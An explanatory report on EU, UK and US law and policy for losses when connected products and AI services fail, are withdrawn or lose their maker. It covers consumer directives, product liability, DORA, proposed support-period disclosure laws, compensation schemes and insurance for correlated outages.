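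A maker must report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the steps:

1. Within 24 hours, the maker sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends general information and a first assessment.
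3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the 72-hour report for a severe incident.

The maker must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

It is unclear whether an ordinary outage counts as a severe incident under the Act. An incident is severe if it harms a product's ability to protect the availability of important functions, and an outage that leaves a bed's controls unresponsive all night could fit that description. The early warning must state whether the maker suspects a malicious act, which suggests that accidents can count too. But a vendor could argue that its server failure did not affect the product's security.

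The reports go to ENISA and a national cybersecurity team. The national team can inform the public, or require the maker to do so, if that is in the public interest. Otherwise the maker decides whether to publish an account.

### What a consumer has paid for

Two EU directives from 2019 give consumers rights when a product or service falls short of the contract. *Directive (EU) 2019/771* covers goods, including those that could not perform their functions without a digital service. A robot that cannot talk without a server fits this description well.

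The buyer's claim is against the seller, often a shop, which is responsible for the digital service that comes with the goods even if the maker runs it. The seller must also make sure the buyer receives the updates needed to keep the goods working as the contract requires. The seller's liability lasts at least two years from delivery, and longer if the contract promises the digital service for longer. The buyer can first ask for a repair or replacement. If neither is possible, the buyer can claim a price reduction, or return the goods for a refund if the fault is more than minor.

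The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), on digital content and services, covers a ChatGPT subscription because the subscription is not attached to any goods. It also covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money. The service must have the continuity and security that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. In a dispute over a continuing service, the vendor generally has to prove that it met this standard.

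The word "normal" could weaken this protection. OpenAI and Anthropic report that their chatbots are down about half a percent of the time, so a vendor could argue that a four-hour failure is normal for a chatbot. A consumer has a weaker claim if every vendor is equally unreliable, but would have a much stronger one after a failure lasting several days.

Even a successful claim over an outage is worth little. The usual remedy is to restore the service, and any price reduction covers only the time it fell short. On a subscription of €20 a month, the reduction for a full day's outage is about 67 cents. Neither directive sets compensation for other losses, such as those from a missed deadline. *Digital content and services*, a guide from the consumer advice centre ECC Finland, lists compensation among the matters left to national law.

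### Leaving after a harmful change

The European Union's digital-content directive also limits forced updates. Under Article 19, the vendor of a continuing service may make changes beyond those needed to meet the contract only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. The vendor must explain the change clearly and make it at no extra cost to the consumer. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the vendor must give reasonable notice, and the consumer has 30 days to leave without charge. This right to leave does not apply if the vendor lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost.

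Replika removed erotic role play without warning, which seems hard to reconcile with these rules in the case of paying users in the EU. OpenAI gave subscribers 15 days' notice before it removed GPT-4o. Whether that was reasonable could depend on how much a typical user had built around the model. A court might also have to decide whether a newer model that OpenAI considered better had made the service worse.

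The right to leave helps someone who has paid for a year in advance, because the vendor must refund the unused months. It adds little for someone who pays monthly, who can usually cancel anyway. It doesn't help people who wanted to keep the old model, as most of the #keep4o posters did.

The digital-content directive, including its rule on changes, does not apply to a service that comes with goods under the same sales contract. If there is doubt, the law presumes that the service is part of the sale. The sale-of-goods directive has no matching rule on changes, so a person whose home robot loses a feature in an update would have to argue that the robot no longer matches the contract. It is uncertain which directive would govern a subscription like Eight Sleep's Autopilot, which customers pay for separately but must take for the first year.

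### The right to repair

The right-to-repair directive took full effect on 31 July 2026. It mainly deals with broken hardware, and EUbusiness' *EU Directive on repair of goods* (2026) describes its aim as more sustainable consumption. If a buyer chooses repair over replacement while the seller is still liable, the seller's liability lasts another year. For some products, including washing machines, fridges and phones, the maker must offer repairs at a reasonable price even after that liability ends, and may not use software to block independent repairs without a good reason.

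Companion robots like Moxie are not on the list. Adding them would help an owner whose robot has a worn-out motor, but it would not require the maker to keep servers running, because the directive does not treat that as a repair.

### Liability for injury and damage

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, deals with harm caused by defective products. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a starting date settled by a correction in May 2026. The 1985 law still governs earlier products. In Germany, Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new law will cover apps, software and AI systems, and that consumers will also be able to claim for lost data.

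Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Software counts as a product even if it runs only in the cloud, and the directive's recitals (the explanatory notes at its start) make clear that this includes AI systems.

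Several of the rules suit centrally serviced products well:

- A maker usually escapes liability if the defect arose after the sale. That defence fails if the cause was its own software update, or a missing update that was necessary for safety, as long as the maker could still send updates.
- A product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection may be defective.
- The maker can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so a liability cap like the one in CrowdStrike's contract with Delta would have no effect on such a claim.
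- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or its causal role once the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker can then try to disprove it.
- If the maker is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. An injured person may therefore have someone to claim from after a foreign maker goes bankrupt.

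However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage: death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. Compensation extends to the financial losses that follow from such damage, such as wages lost while a broken arm heals. The recitals state that purely economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. Applied to some typical failures, the rules give these results:

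| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A home robot drops its owner, who breaks an arm and misses a month's work | Yes, including the wages | Personal injury |
| A faulty update makes the robot smash a glass door | Yes | Damage to other property |
| A faulty update destroys family photos that have no backup | Yes | Loss of private data |
| A faulty update bricks the robot | No | The defective product itself is excluded |
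| A faulty update destroys a freelancer's client files | No | Data used for work is excluded |
| An outage costs a freelancer a day's income | No | Purely economic loss |
| An outage costs a company its sales | No | Only people can claim, and the loss is purely economic |

The directive can have odd results for freelancers. Suppose a designer uses one laptop for both work and private life, and a defective charger sets it on fire. The designer can claim for the laptop, because the directive excludes property only if it is used exclusively for work. But the designer can't claim for the work files on it, because the directive excludes data used even partly for work. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to prevent too many lawsuits.

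In the earlier recall example, the maker would owe the father's medical costs if the robot's arm slipped and injured him. But if the maker recalled the robot in time, the family would have no claim under this directive for the $1,460 it spent on care and lost in wages while the robot was away. Because the maker owes less if it acts early, the directive encourages prompt recalls, but it leaves the household to cover the losses they cause.

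AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, can lose money without injuring anyone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan, an American bank, leaves customers to bear any losses an AI agent causes. According to ActuIA, the directive will make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people, but not for lost money, even if the company was not at fault for the harm.

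Like a liability cap, leaving out purely economic loss protects vendors from ruinous claims but weakens their incentive to prevent large outages. People can still use other national laws, such as contract law, which the directive leaves in place.

### Britain requires a date

The UK's product security rules, made under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, cover most household products that connect to the internet or a home network. The maker must publish the minimum period during which it will supply security updates, with an end date. It must also avoid easily guessed default passwords and give people a way to report security flaws. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

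The UK sets no minimum period for security updates. A maker that promises six months of them complies, as long as it publishes the end date. This leaves the choice to buyers, who may sensibly accept a short period for a cheap lamp and refuse it for an expensive robot. But the date covers only security updates, and the maker does not have to state how long it will run the servers, which could matter far more to someone buying a robot that talks.

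### What American buyers could find out

The United States has no general federal law that sets a minimum support period for connected household products. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, tested how much buyers could find out about how long makers would support such products. Their paper, *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), covers 184 products in 64 categories, including smart beds, robot vacuum cleaners and blood glucose monitors. For each product, the staff spent up to three minutes looking for the support period on the product's web page, then up to three minutes searching Google.

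The researchers found no support period on 163 of the 184 product pages (88.6%). The search found one for 60 products, including 43 whose own pages didn't show one. A buyer who used both methods would have found a support period for 64 products and none for the other 120 (65%).

Some of the answers were also wrong or unclear. Two pages promised "lifetime" support, but the maker's own support page gave an end date in 2028 for one product and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. For another product, Google's AI summary gave the battery life, three to six months, as the support period.

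The survey measured what a hurried buyer would see, and some makers may have put the date in a manual or warranty that the staff did not open. Most of the products came from lists of the best or most popular models, and lesser-known brands could well be worse.

FTC staff suggested that existing law might already apply to software updates. A written warranty on a product costing more than $15 must be available before the sale and make clear what it covers, so silence about updates could break that rule. A maker that advertises a smart feature and then stops the updates that feature needs could be deceiving buyers. Withdrawing updates might also be an unfair practice if it causes substantial harm that buyers can't reasonably avoid. These are possible arguments in a staff paper and create no new duty.

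### The Revolv hub

The FTC had considered a shutdown of this kind eight years earlier. Revolv made a $300 hub that controlled lights, locks and other home devices. Nest, a smart-home company owned by Google's parent, bought Revolv in 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In 2016 Nest announced that it would turn off the hub's servers that May, after which the hub would not work at all.

FTC staff investigated whether making Revolv hubs unusable was unfair to customers. In July 2016 they wrote to Nest that buyers would not reasonably expect the company to do this, and that it could cause buyers substantial harm they could not avoid. The staff still closed the case without action, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was offering full refunds.

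The letter shows that the FTC can use its general powers against a company that bricks its own products. But it set no binding precedent, and the outcome depended on an owner rich enough to refund everyone, which Embodied did not have when it closed.

Other American efforts mostly aim to inform consumers. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules in 2024 for a voluntary security label that would let buyers look up a product's support period. In early 2026, legislators in Massachusetts put forward bills that would make companies disclose how long they will support a connected device and warn owners before support ends. American law is much stricter about safety defects in cars, which the maker must remedy for free.

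### Banks have to plan their exit

A business that buys cloud or AI services generally has to protect itself through its contract. Finance is the main exception, because a bank's failure can harm people who had no say in its choice of supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU, and it covers nearly every kind of digital service, including rented AI models.

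For a service that supports a critical function, the firm must have a tested plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting its own business. The contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running. The firm must also keep a register of its technology contracts, report major incidents, and test its systems regularly. The largest firms must let testers simulate a real attack at least once every three years.

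An EU bank that used GPT-4o to read loan applications would therefore need a replacement plan before OpenAI announced a retirement date. The wholesaler in the earlier example, which used Gemini to read invoices, has no such legal duty and may not think about a replacement until it receives a retirement notice.

DORA also lets European regulators supervise the technology suppliers on which the financial system depends most. In November 2025 they published the first list of 19 suppliers, which includes the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. The regulators can inspect these suppliers, demand information and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier for refusing to cooperate with an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop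 using a supplier, though this is hard to do when most banks depend on it.

The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the financial regulators then set requirements for them, such as reporting serious incidents and testing their ability to recover. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. By then the Amazon outage had locked customers of Lloyds and Halifax out of their accounts. In January 2026 a committee of MPs urged the Treasury to designate the main cloud and AI suppliers by the end of the year.

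### Switching cloud provider

The EU Data Act gives every customer of a cloud service, including freelancers and small firms, the right to switch providers. The provider can require no more than two months' notice. It must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, though it can take up to seven months if it shows that a faster move is technically impossible. It must keep the service running during the switch and give the customer at least another 30 days afterward to retrieve data. It may charge no more than its own costs for the switch until 12 January 2027, after which switching must be free.

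An AI model that a company offers as a cloud service probably counts, but the right covers the customer's data, not the vendor's technology. A firm that has fine-tuned GPT-4o could take its training examples and the model's past replies, but almost certainly not the model itself, because the provider can withhold its trade secrets. The Act makes it easier to leave a provider while its service is still running, but it doesn't help once the provider fails, and it doesn't stop a vendor from retiring a model.

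In November 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting custom-made services and smaller providers from some of these rules, but only for contracts signed by 12 September 2025. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws.

### A claim for a bricked robot

Suppose a family in the EU buys a companion robot from an electronics shop in January 2028 for €1,200. The advertising and the contract promise that the robot will be able to hold conversations for three years. After 18 months the maker goes bankrupt and its servers shut down, so the robot can still blink but can no longer talk.

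The family's best claim is against the shop, under the sale-of-goods directive. The robot no longer does what the contract promised, and the shop is responsible for the missing service even though it never ran the servers. The shop can't repair the robot, and a new one of the same model would have the same problem, so the family can return it and ask for the €1,200 back. National law may let the shop deduct something for the time the robot worked. If the shop assumes a five-year life, the 18 months of use would be 30% of that, and the refund would be €840.

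If the family bought the robot directly from the maker, it has the same right, but the maker is insolvent. The family would receive €60 at five cents on the dollar, the rate in the earlier bankruptcy example. Where someone bought the robot could therefore matter more than any law about robots. This is hard on shops, which have to refund customers for a failure they did not cause and may recover little from the bankrupt maker. But a large retailer, like a lender, can question a young company about its finances before stocking its products.

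The three-year promise would also have kept the shop liable if the servers had closed after 30 months. If the contract had mentioned no period, the shop would probably argue that its liability had ended after two years. The family could point to the date on the box, which under the Cyber Resilience Act would usually be at least five years away. But that date refers to security updates, so the argument might fail.

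The other laws add little. The Product Liability Directive does not cover damage to the robot itself, so the family could use it only if the robot had hurt someone or damaged something else. A child's ordinary sadness at losing the robot would not count as an injury. The maker should have warned the family before it closed, but the penalty for failing to do so is a fine, which does not go to the family.

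An American family would be in a weaker position. The robot worked when the shop sold it, so a claim under ordinary warranty law would be difficult unless the seller had promised the service for a set time. The FTC could investigate, as it did with Revolv, but it would be unlikely to get refunds from a company with no money.

### A claim for a lost day

Suppose a self-employed translator in the EU pays €20 a month for a chatbot, and the service goes down for eight working hours. The translator can't finish a job in time, so the client gives it to someone else and the translator loses €250.

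The digital-content directive protects only consumers, so it does not cover the translator, who bought the subscription for work. Someone who pays for the same chatbot to plan holidays could ask for the 67-cent price reduction. If the translator also uses the chatbot privately, some countries might treat the subscription as a consumer purchase, but the reduction would still be 67 cents.

The Product Liability Directive does not cover the €250 loss either, because the outage injured nobody and damaged no property, so the loss is purely economic. If the failure had also destroyed the half-finished translation, the directive would exclude that too, because it is data used for work.

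The translator's remaining option is a contract claim, which would require showing that the vendor promised a level of availability and broke the promise. Terms for a €20-a-month subscription seldom include such a promise. If they did, the vendor would probably rely on a clause that excludes lost income or caps what it owes. With a cap of twelve months' fees, the translator could recover at most €240, and a court case would cost far more. National law may invalidate an unfair clause, even in a contract between businesses, but the translator would need a lawyer to find out whether it does.

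The translator will probably recover nothing. No law makes the chatbot company provide a fallback or pay for the lost day. If the same outage had hit the translator's bank, DORA would have required the bank to have a plan for customers to keep making payments.

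## Which obligations would have reduced the losses

Seven further duties, most of them on vendors, might reduce the losses that current law leaves with users. Requiring basic functions to work offline and updates to be released in stages would have prevented a lot of harm fairly cheaply. Requiring compensation would have helped less, because it comes after the harm and depends on the vendor still being able to pay.

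| Case | Failure | Length | Main losses | Fallback | Payment to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud, 2025 | Outage | 14½ hours | Sales, office work, sleep | Older methods; none for a hot bed | Credits at most, for Amazon's own customers |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | Hours to ten days | Flights, hospital services, staff time | Repair by hand | Small settlement offers; Delta is still suing |
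| Jeep hybrids, 2025 | Faulty update | A day or more | Use of the car | Another car | Free repair |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 2026 | Outages | 2 to 3½ hours | Delayed work | Gemini, smaller models | None reported |
| GPT-4o, 2025–26 | Model withdrawn | Permanent | Companions, work routines | Newer models | None reported |
| Moxie, 2024–25 | Maker closed | Permanent | Conversation with a $799 robot | OpenMoxie, for owners with the skill | No refunds |
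| Fisker Ocean, from 2024 | Maker bankrupt | Permanent | Resale value, warranty, updates | Owners' association | Buybacks for some borrowers; about $4,300 each in Sweden |
| Chevrolet Bolt, from 2021 | Recall | 8 to 21 months to reach half the cars | Range, indoor parking | Shorter trips, extra charging | Free remedy; $1,400 for some |
| Baidu robotaxis, 2026 | Fleet stopped | Up to two hours; service suspended for four months | Time of passengers and other drivers | Human drivers | A free ride and small vouchers |

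All nine failures affected many people at once, and few of those people could have prevented them. When users received anything, the amount mostly depended on the product's price or the vendor's goodwill, and seldom on what the user had lost. The cases differ most in how long the failure lasted and whether the vendor stayed in business. Amazon could repair its servers and could have paid compensation, but Embodied was soon unable to do either, so only something it had built or paid for in advance would have helped Moxie's owners.

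### Basic functions that work offline

In a letter to the FTC, the American consumer groups Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG (2024) asked that a product's core functions keep working when the internet fails or the maker stops sending updates. The repair company iFixit and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also signed. They want an oven that still heats food and an e-bike that starts without a server. Some makers already do this. When Ecobee ended support for its first smart thermostats after 16 years, it told owners that the devices would still control the heating.

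A duty to keep basic functions working offline would have helped Eight Sleep's customers most, and would have required only a software update. A robotaxi would need to be able to get out of traffic while offline, which takes far more testing but might have cleared much of the jam in Wuhan. The duty would not have helped ChatGPT users, because a chatbot can't work without its model.

Moxie is the hardest case because its main function was conversation, and a robot that converses offline needs a more powerful processor and a model small enough to run on it. If the extra hardware cost $150, the price would rise by nearly a fifth, and families would be paying for a backup that converses less well and that they might never need. A sensible rule would therefore cover only functions that the device's own hardware can perform. Moxie stored the software for many of its activities on the robot itself,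 so even this narrower rule might have saved some of them.

### Updates in stages, with a way back

Microsoft already requires security companies that work closely with Windows to release updates gradually. The consumer groups did not ask the FTC for a similar rule, probably because their letter is about products that lose support.

A duty to release updates in stages would have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's file and the Jeep update. Waymo's school-bus fault would have been harder to catch, because engineers took weeks to identify it, but keeping the release to a tenth of the fleet for those weeks would have cut dangerous encounters by roughly nine-tenths. The duty would not have prevented the Amazon outage, which came from an old flaw in software already running.

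The main drawback is delay, which can be dangerous when an update fixes a security flaw, so a law should not set one waiting time for every update. It could instead require the vendor to decide before each release which signs of trouble would make it stop the release, and to keep the previous version ready. The wait might then be an hour for an urgent security fix and a month for a change to how a car drives.

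Keeping the previous version of an AI model ready means keeping some computers running it. OpenAI could bring back GPT-4o within a day because it still had the model and the computers. Besides crashes, the warning signs need to include behavior such as users repeating a request or abandoning a task.

### Notice and a stated support period

Consumer Reports' *Model Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act* (2025) is a draft law for American states. A maker would have to publish a date until which it will support the product. It could extend the date but not bring it forward, and it would have to warn owners six months before support ends and again on the day it ends. In a survey cited in Consumer Reports' *The Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Law* (2025), 72% of Americans who had bought smart devices wanted a law requiring makers to disclose support periods.

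California's version, SB 898, passed the state Senate by 30 votes to 8 but lost some of its force in the Assembly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 898* (2026), the bill's author agreed to replace a five-year minimum support period with one that matches what a consumer could reasonably expect from the product's nature, price and advertising, and from the support periods of comparable products. The comparison with other products is a weak standard, because if every maker of home robots promised one year, one year would start to look reasonable. GovBuddy's *SB 898* (2026) records that the appropriations committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, which stopped its progress. The New York State Senate lists a similar bill in its Rules committee.

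Advance notice of a shutdown can do little on its own to reduce buyers' losses. In May 2024, Spotify told owners of Car Thing, its $90 music player for cars, that the device would stop working that December. Owners had more than six months' warning, but the product had been on sale for less than two years. Printing the date when support would end on the box would have been more useful, because buyers could have seen it before they paid.

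A coalition of business groups that included General Motors, which made the Bolt, opposed SB 898 unless legislators amended it. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, argues in its letter for the coalition that makers can't predict years ahead how long they will be able to support a product. For instance, a mobile network may close and cut off the connected features of cars that still drive well. Makers might protect themselves by promising less than they expect to deliver. CalChamber proposes that they promise updates for as long as is reasonably feasible.

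Some makers would probably choose cautious dates. But even a cautious date gives buyers more information than a promise to continue for as long as is feasible, which gives them almost none. A maker that expects to do better can also promise more and win customers from its rivals. The amended bill also deals with the closed mobile network by letting a maker shorten the period if an outside service disappears and the maker can't reasonably replace it.

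CalChamber also objects that companies often have no contact details for their customers, especially those who paid cash. That is true, but a connected product can usually show a message on its own screen or in its app. The amended bill calls for this where practicable and does not require makers to collect anyone's details.

The Consumer Technology Association, another opponent, prefers a voluntary federal security label, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark. Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG point out that a company can use the label even if it states that it has no plans to give a support period.

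None of this would have saved Moxie. SB 898 lets a maker shorten the support period if insolvency seriously impairs its ability to provide support, and even without that exception, an insolvent maker's promise of support would have been worth little. The bill also covers only physical products, so it would not apply to ChatGPT. Six months' notice would have helped people who depended on GPT-4o, and the wholesaler that had 20 working days to move its invoice system to a new Gemini model. The vendor would have to pay for the computers needed to run the old model for those extra months.

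### Software or money left behind

Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG want makers that end support for a product to supply tools that let owners use the hardware in other ways. They also want legal protection for outsiders who write replacement software, because a company that wrote it for an abandoned speaker, for example, could face a copyright lawsuit. Others want the code put in escrow or made public when the maker fails.

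These proposals suit Fisker owners, who had an association, technicians and a valuable car to save. They would have helped fewer Moxie owners because most families can't run a server, although one volunteer or small company could run one for thousands of families if the law and the robot's software allowed it. They would not help GPT-4o users unless OpenAI published the model, and the lawsuits over suicides are a good reason not to publish it.

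Somebody also has to pay for the servers. The consumer groups want makers to calculate the cost of supporting every device they sell. A stricter rule would make them set that amount aside in a trust that creditors can't touch. If the servers for a talking robot cost $3 a month, two years would cost $72, or 9% of Moxie's price. An administrator could use the fund to keep the servers running while someone looked for a buyer or finished a home version.

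The best argument against such a fund is that it takes money from young companies when they most need it. For 20,000 robots it would hold $1.44 million, which a start-up might otherwise spend on improving the robot or avoiding bankruptcy. But without the fund, customers bear the risk of a bankruptcy, and few of them know it. A smaller fund covering six months would cost $18 a robot and still give families far longer than the seven weeks Embodied managed.

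### Payment for loss of use

Consumer Reports' model act would let people sue for the cost of a substitute product during repairs, wages lost to repair time, and other consequential losses. But they could sue only if the maker broke the act's rules, for example by ending support without notice. A vendor that published its support date and then had an eight-hour outage would owe nothing under the act.

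A broader duty that covered outages and recalls themselves could have helped the ride-hail driver who lost charging time to the Bolt recall and the passengers in Baidu's stopped robotaxis. It would have been nearly worthless against Embodied. People stuck behind the robotaxis would have received nothing unless the duty extended beyond customers.

Full compensation would be expensive. If a chatbot company had 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and each lost $5 an hour, as the bookkeeper does, compensating them for an eight-hour outage would cost $400 million, or two months' revenue. One such outage a year would add $3.33 a month to each subscription, and people who use the chatbot for recipes would pay to insure people who use it for work. The company would also have to check millions of claims.

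A small fixed payment avoids much of this. EU law has long made airlines pay passengers set sums for some delays, whatever the delay cost them. If the chatbot company owed each subscriber $5 for any outage longer than four hours, the same failure would cost it $50 million, or about 42 cents a month per subscription when spread over a year. That is enough to justify some investment in reliability. The payment would cover only part of a heavy user's loss, so heavy users would still have a reason to keep a fallback.

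A maker that must pay owners from the day it announces a recall may also delay the announcement, so payments could begin only if the repair takes longer than, say, a month. Dealers get 1% of the price per month for unsold recalled cars. If owners of the older Bolts had received 40% of that rate, to match the share of range they lost, the owner of a $35,000 car would have received $140 a month. Eight months of payments for all 57,414 cars would have cost General Motors about $64 million, compared with the $1 billion it expected to spend on extending the recall.

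### Incident reports and named suppliers

A committee of British MPs wants the Treasury to designate the main cloud and AI suppliers as critical to finance, which would oblige them to report serious incidents to regulators. A wider duty would require vendors to publish the cause of any large failure and to name the suppliers whose failure could stop their service.

Reports would not have shortened the outages they described. They help later, and mostly help other people, such as Baidu's competitors or a firm choosing a backup for Claude. Outsiders can do a lot with public records, as Wu did by assembling 5,868 incidents from 30 providers, but a registry like this can't include what vendors never publish.

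Vendors reasonably worry that a list of suppliers would show attackers where to strike. Attackers do exploit outages. *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026) reports that phishing messages followed within about a day of the email service's failure in November 2026. But users notice an outage whether or not the vendor explains it, and much about the largest data centres is already public. Vendors could give regulators the technical details in confidence, and give customers the names of the main suppliers and the rough share of traffic each one handles.

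Lawyers may also advise a vendor to admit as little as possible if customers can use its incident report in court. American law deals with this problem in transport by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI incidents would make frank reports more likely, and claimants could still demand the underlying evidence. Writing the reports would cost little compared with most of the other duties.

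### Plans made by those who depend on the service

Financial regulators in the EU already make banks prepare for the loss of a supplier. The same duty could apply to hospitals, airlines and emergency services, because the people who rely on them suffer when they stop working. The CrowdStrike failure offers some support for this, since other airlines recovered sooner than Delta from the same faulty file. Better preparation might also have helped some of the 759 hospitals whose networks were disrupted.

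A plan is useful only if staff have practised it. Suppose a hospital's billing office employs 200 people, and AI saves them a fifth of their time. A half-day exercise without AI would lose about 160 hours of work, or $6,400 at $40 an hour. Staff would learn which tasks stop altogether without AI. Regular exercises might also slow the loss of skill that the Polish colonoscopy study may have found.

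Hospitals should have to prepare for a vendor's mistakes, even if that can seem unfair, because they know which of their tasks can't wait an hour and the vendor doesn't. The duty to keep a written plan and run an annual exercise should apply only to services that the public can't easily replace. It would be a heavy burden on a two-person design studio, whose clients can go elsewhere if it fails. Households would benefit indirectly, as patients and passengers, but the duty would not help a family whose robot has stopped talking.

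### What the market gets wrong, and what rules could make worse

Shoppers can't tell by looking at a bed whether its buttons work offline. If that feature adds $20 to the price, a maker that includes it may lose sales to one that doesn't, even if most buyers would pay the $20 once they understood the difference. Consumer Reports (2026) made a similar case for SB 898, citing the FTC's survey of product pages.

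Customers can't easily leave after the purchase. In July 2024 the maker of the Snoo, a $1,695 connected bassinet, moved some of its advertised features to a $19.99 monthly subscription. Existing owners kept them, but anyone who bought a Snoo second-hand would have to pay, which reduced its resale value. Businesses have a similar problem with cloud services. *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) reports that smaller firms in particular have little power to negotiate stronger safeguards.

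When a vendor's product fails, its customers and other people bear part of the loss. For example, a failure with a 10% chance of happening each year might cost the vendor $1 million in refunds and lost sales, its customers $10 million, and people with no connection to the vendor $5 million. Preventing it would be worth $1.6 million a year to everyone together, but only $100,000 to the vendor. A vendor acting in its own interest will therefore spend too little on prevention.

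These are good reasons for some regulation, but rules could also do harm by replacing central servicing with something that may be less reliable. By one incomplete count, Eight Sleep's service was down for about 37 hours in two years. An owner who ran a server at home and took one weekend to replace a failed disk would have had more downtime than that. A good rule would therefore leave the vendor's servers in place and add a way to use the product without them.

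Strict duties can also favour big companies. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, it adds $25 to each robot for a maker that sells 20,000 a year, but 50 cents for one that sells a million. If this drove out small makers, more households would depend on the same few vendors, so each failure would affect more people. CalChamber adds that large manufacturers might stop their products from working with other companies' products if they could be held liable when those connections fail. This risk seems greater for rules about compatibility than for a rule that a bed's own buttons must work.

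Users can sometimes avoid a loss far more cheaply than the vendor can. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. A bookkeeper can open a free backup account with a second chatbot in five minutes, while the first vendor might have to duplicate a data centre to provide the same protection. Owners of a $7,000 bed have no such easy backup, so in that case the vendor should clearly be the one to act.

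### Can insurers cover losses that strike everyone at once?

Insurers can cover moderate failures, and did so with the Amazon outage. CyberCube expected the outage to add claims worth only a low to mid single-digit percentage of cyber insurers' premiums, according to Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025). Bloomberg Government reports that business policies contain few restrictions on widespread failures, because insurers competing for customers don't want to offer narrower terms. By December 2025, insurers were re-examining their waiting periods and exclusions, so this may be changing (Bolivar, 2025, *Cloud outages put cyber coverage under new pressure*).

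Claims Journal (2025) reports that those waiting periods commonly run six to twelve hours, and that a policy may not cover data lost by an outside supplier such as AWS unless it specifically mentions such losses. How an insurer counts the hours can decide a claim. Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* reports that CyberCube treated the Amazon outage as one disruption of 15 to 16 hours, longer than most waiting periods. Parametrix counted two phases, each under eight hours.

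An insurance policy with an eight-hour waiting period would pay nothing for a typical AI outage, however often outages happened. The 709 disruptions to AI services in Wu's registry that lasted between one and 24 hours add up to about 2,587 hours, an average of a little over three and a half hours each.

Microsoft's email failure of 12 and 13 November 2026 lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, long enough to pass the usual waiting periods. Hinton reports that customers still had to prove that they had lost income. This is difficult to prove with email because a message sent a day late often leads to the same sale. A freelancer whose client went elsewhere might also have trouble proving the loss.

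Very large failures are the main difficulty for an insurer. In the earlier example, 100,000 robots depended on one server, and the insurer faced a $50 million bill if it closed. Suppose instead that the robots come from 100 makers with 1,000 customers each, and each maker independently has a 1% chance of closing in a given year. The expected cost is still $500,000 a year. But in more than 99 years out of 100, no more than four makers close and the insurer pays at most $2 million, so it needs far less capital.

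If all 100 makers rent their AI model from one company, though, that company's collapse could stop every robot, and the possible bill is again $50 million. An insurer can avoid this exposure only if it knows who supplies whom, which is a strong reason to make vendors name their suppliers. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes insurers as already exposed to unmodelled risks of this kind, which depend on a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

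Insurers usually pass part of their largest risks to reinsurers. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, found that fear of an extreme event makes reinsurers reluctant to take on cyber risk, and that standard statistical methods can't usually model such events. Investors can take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. In March 2025 the reinsurer Hannover Re renewed one for cloud outages. According to Artemis, it covers only $20 million and reportedly pays only if an outage lasts more than 24 hours. The Amazon outage was too short to qualify. Microsoft's email failure was also too short, by ten minutes, and the bond doesn't cover email.

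Governments could cover losses above what insurers can bear. AM Best's *Geneva Association Says Public Backstop May Be Necessary for Major Cyber Events* (2023) reports the association's view that the United States may need such a scheme, despite the risk that policyholders and insurers would take less care. Governments could limit that risk by making insurers pay a large first share of any loss and charging them for the protection. Without these conditions, taxpayers would subsidise vendors that save money by sharing a single data centre.

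Many businesses can't tell whether their insurance covers AI failures. A study by the research organisation RAND found that most American insurers have taken no position on AI losses, according to Hinton's (2026) summary, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL names an outage at a critical AI provider as one of four main ways AI could cause losses, but does not say which kind of policy would pay.

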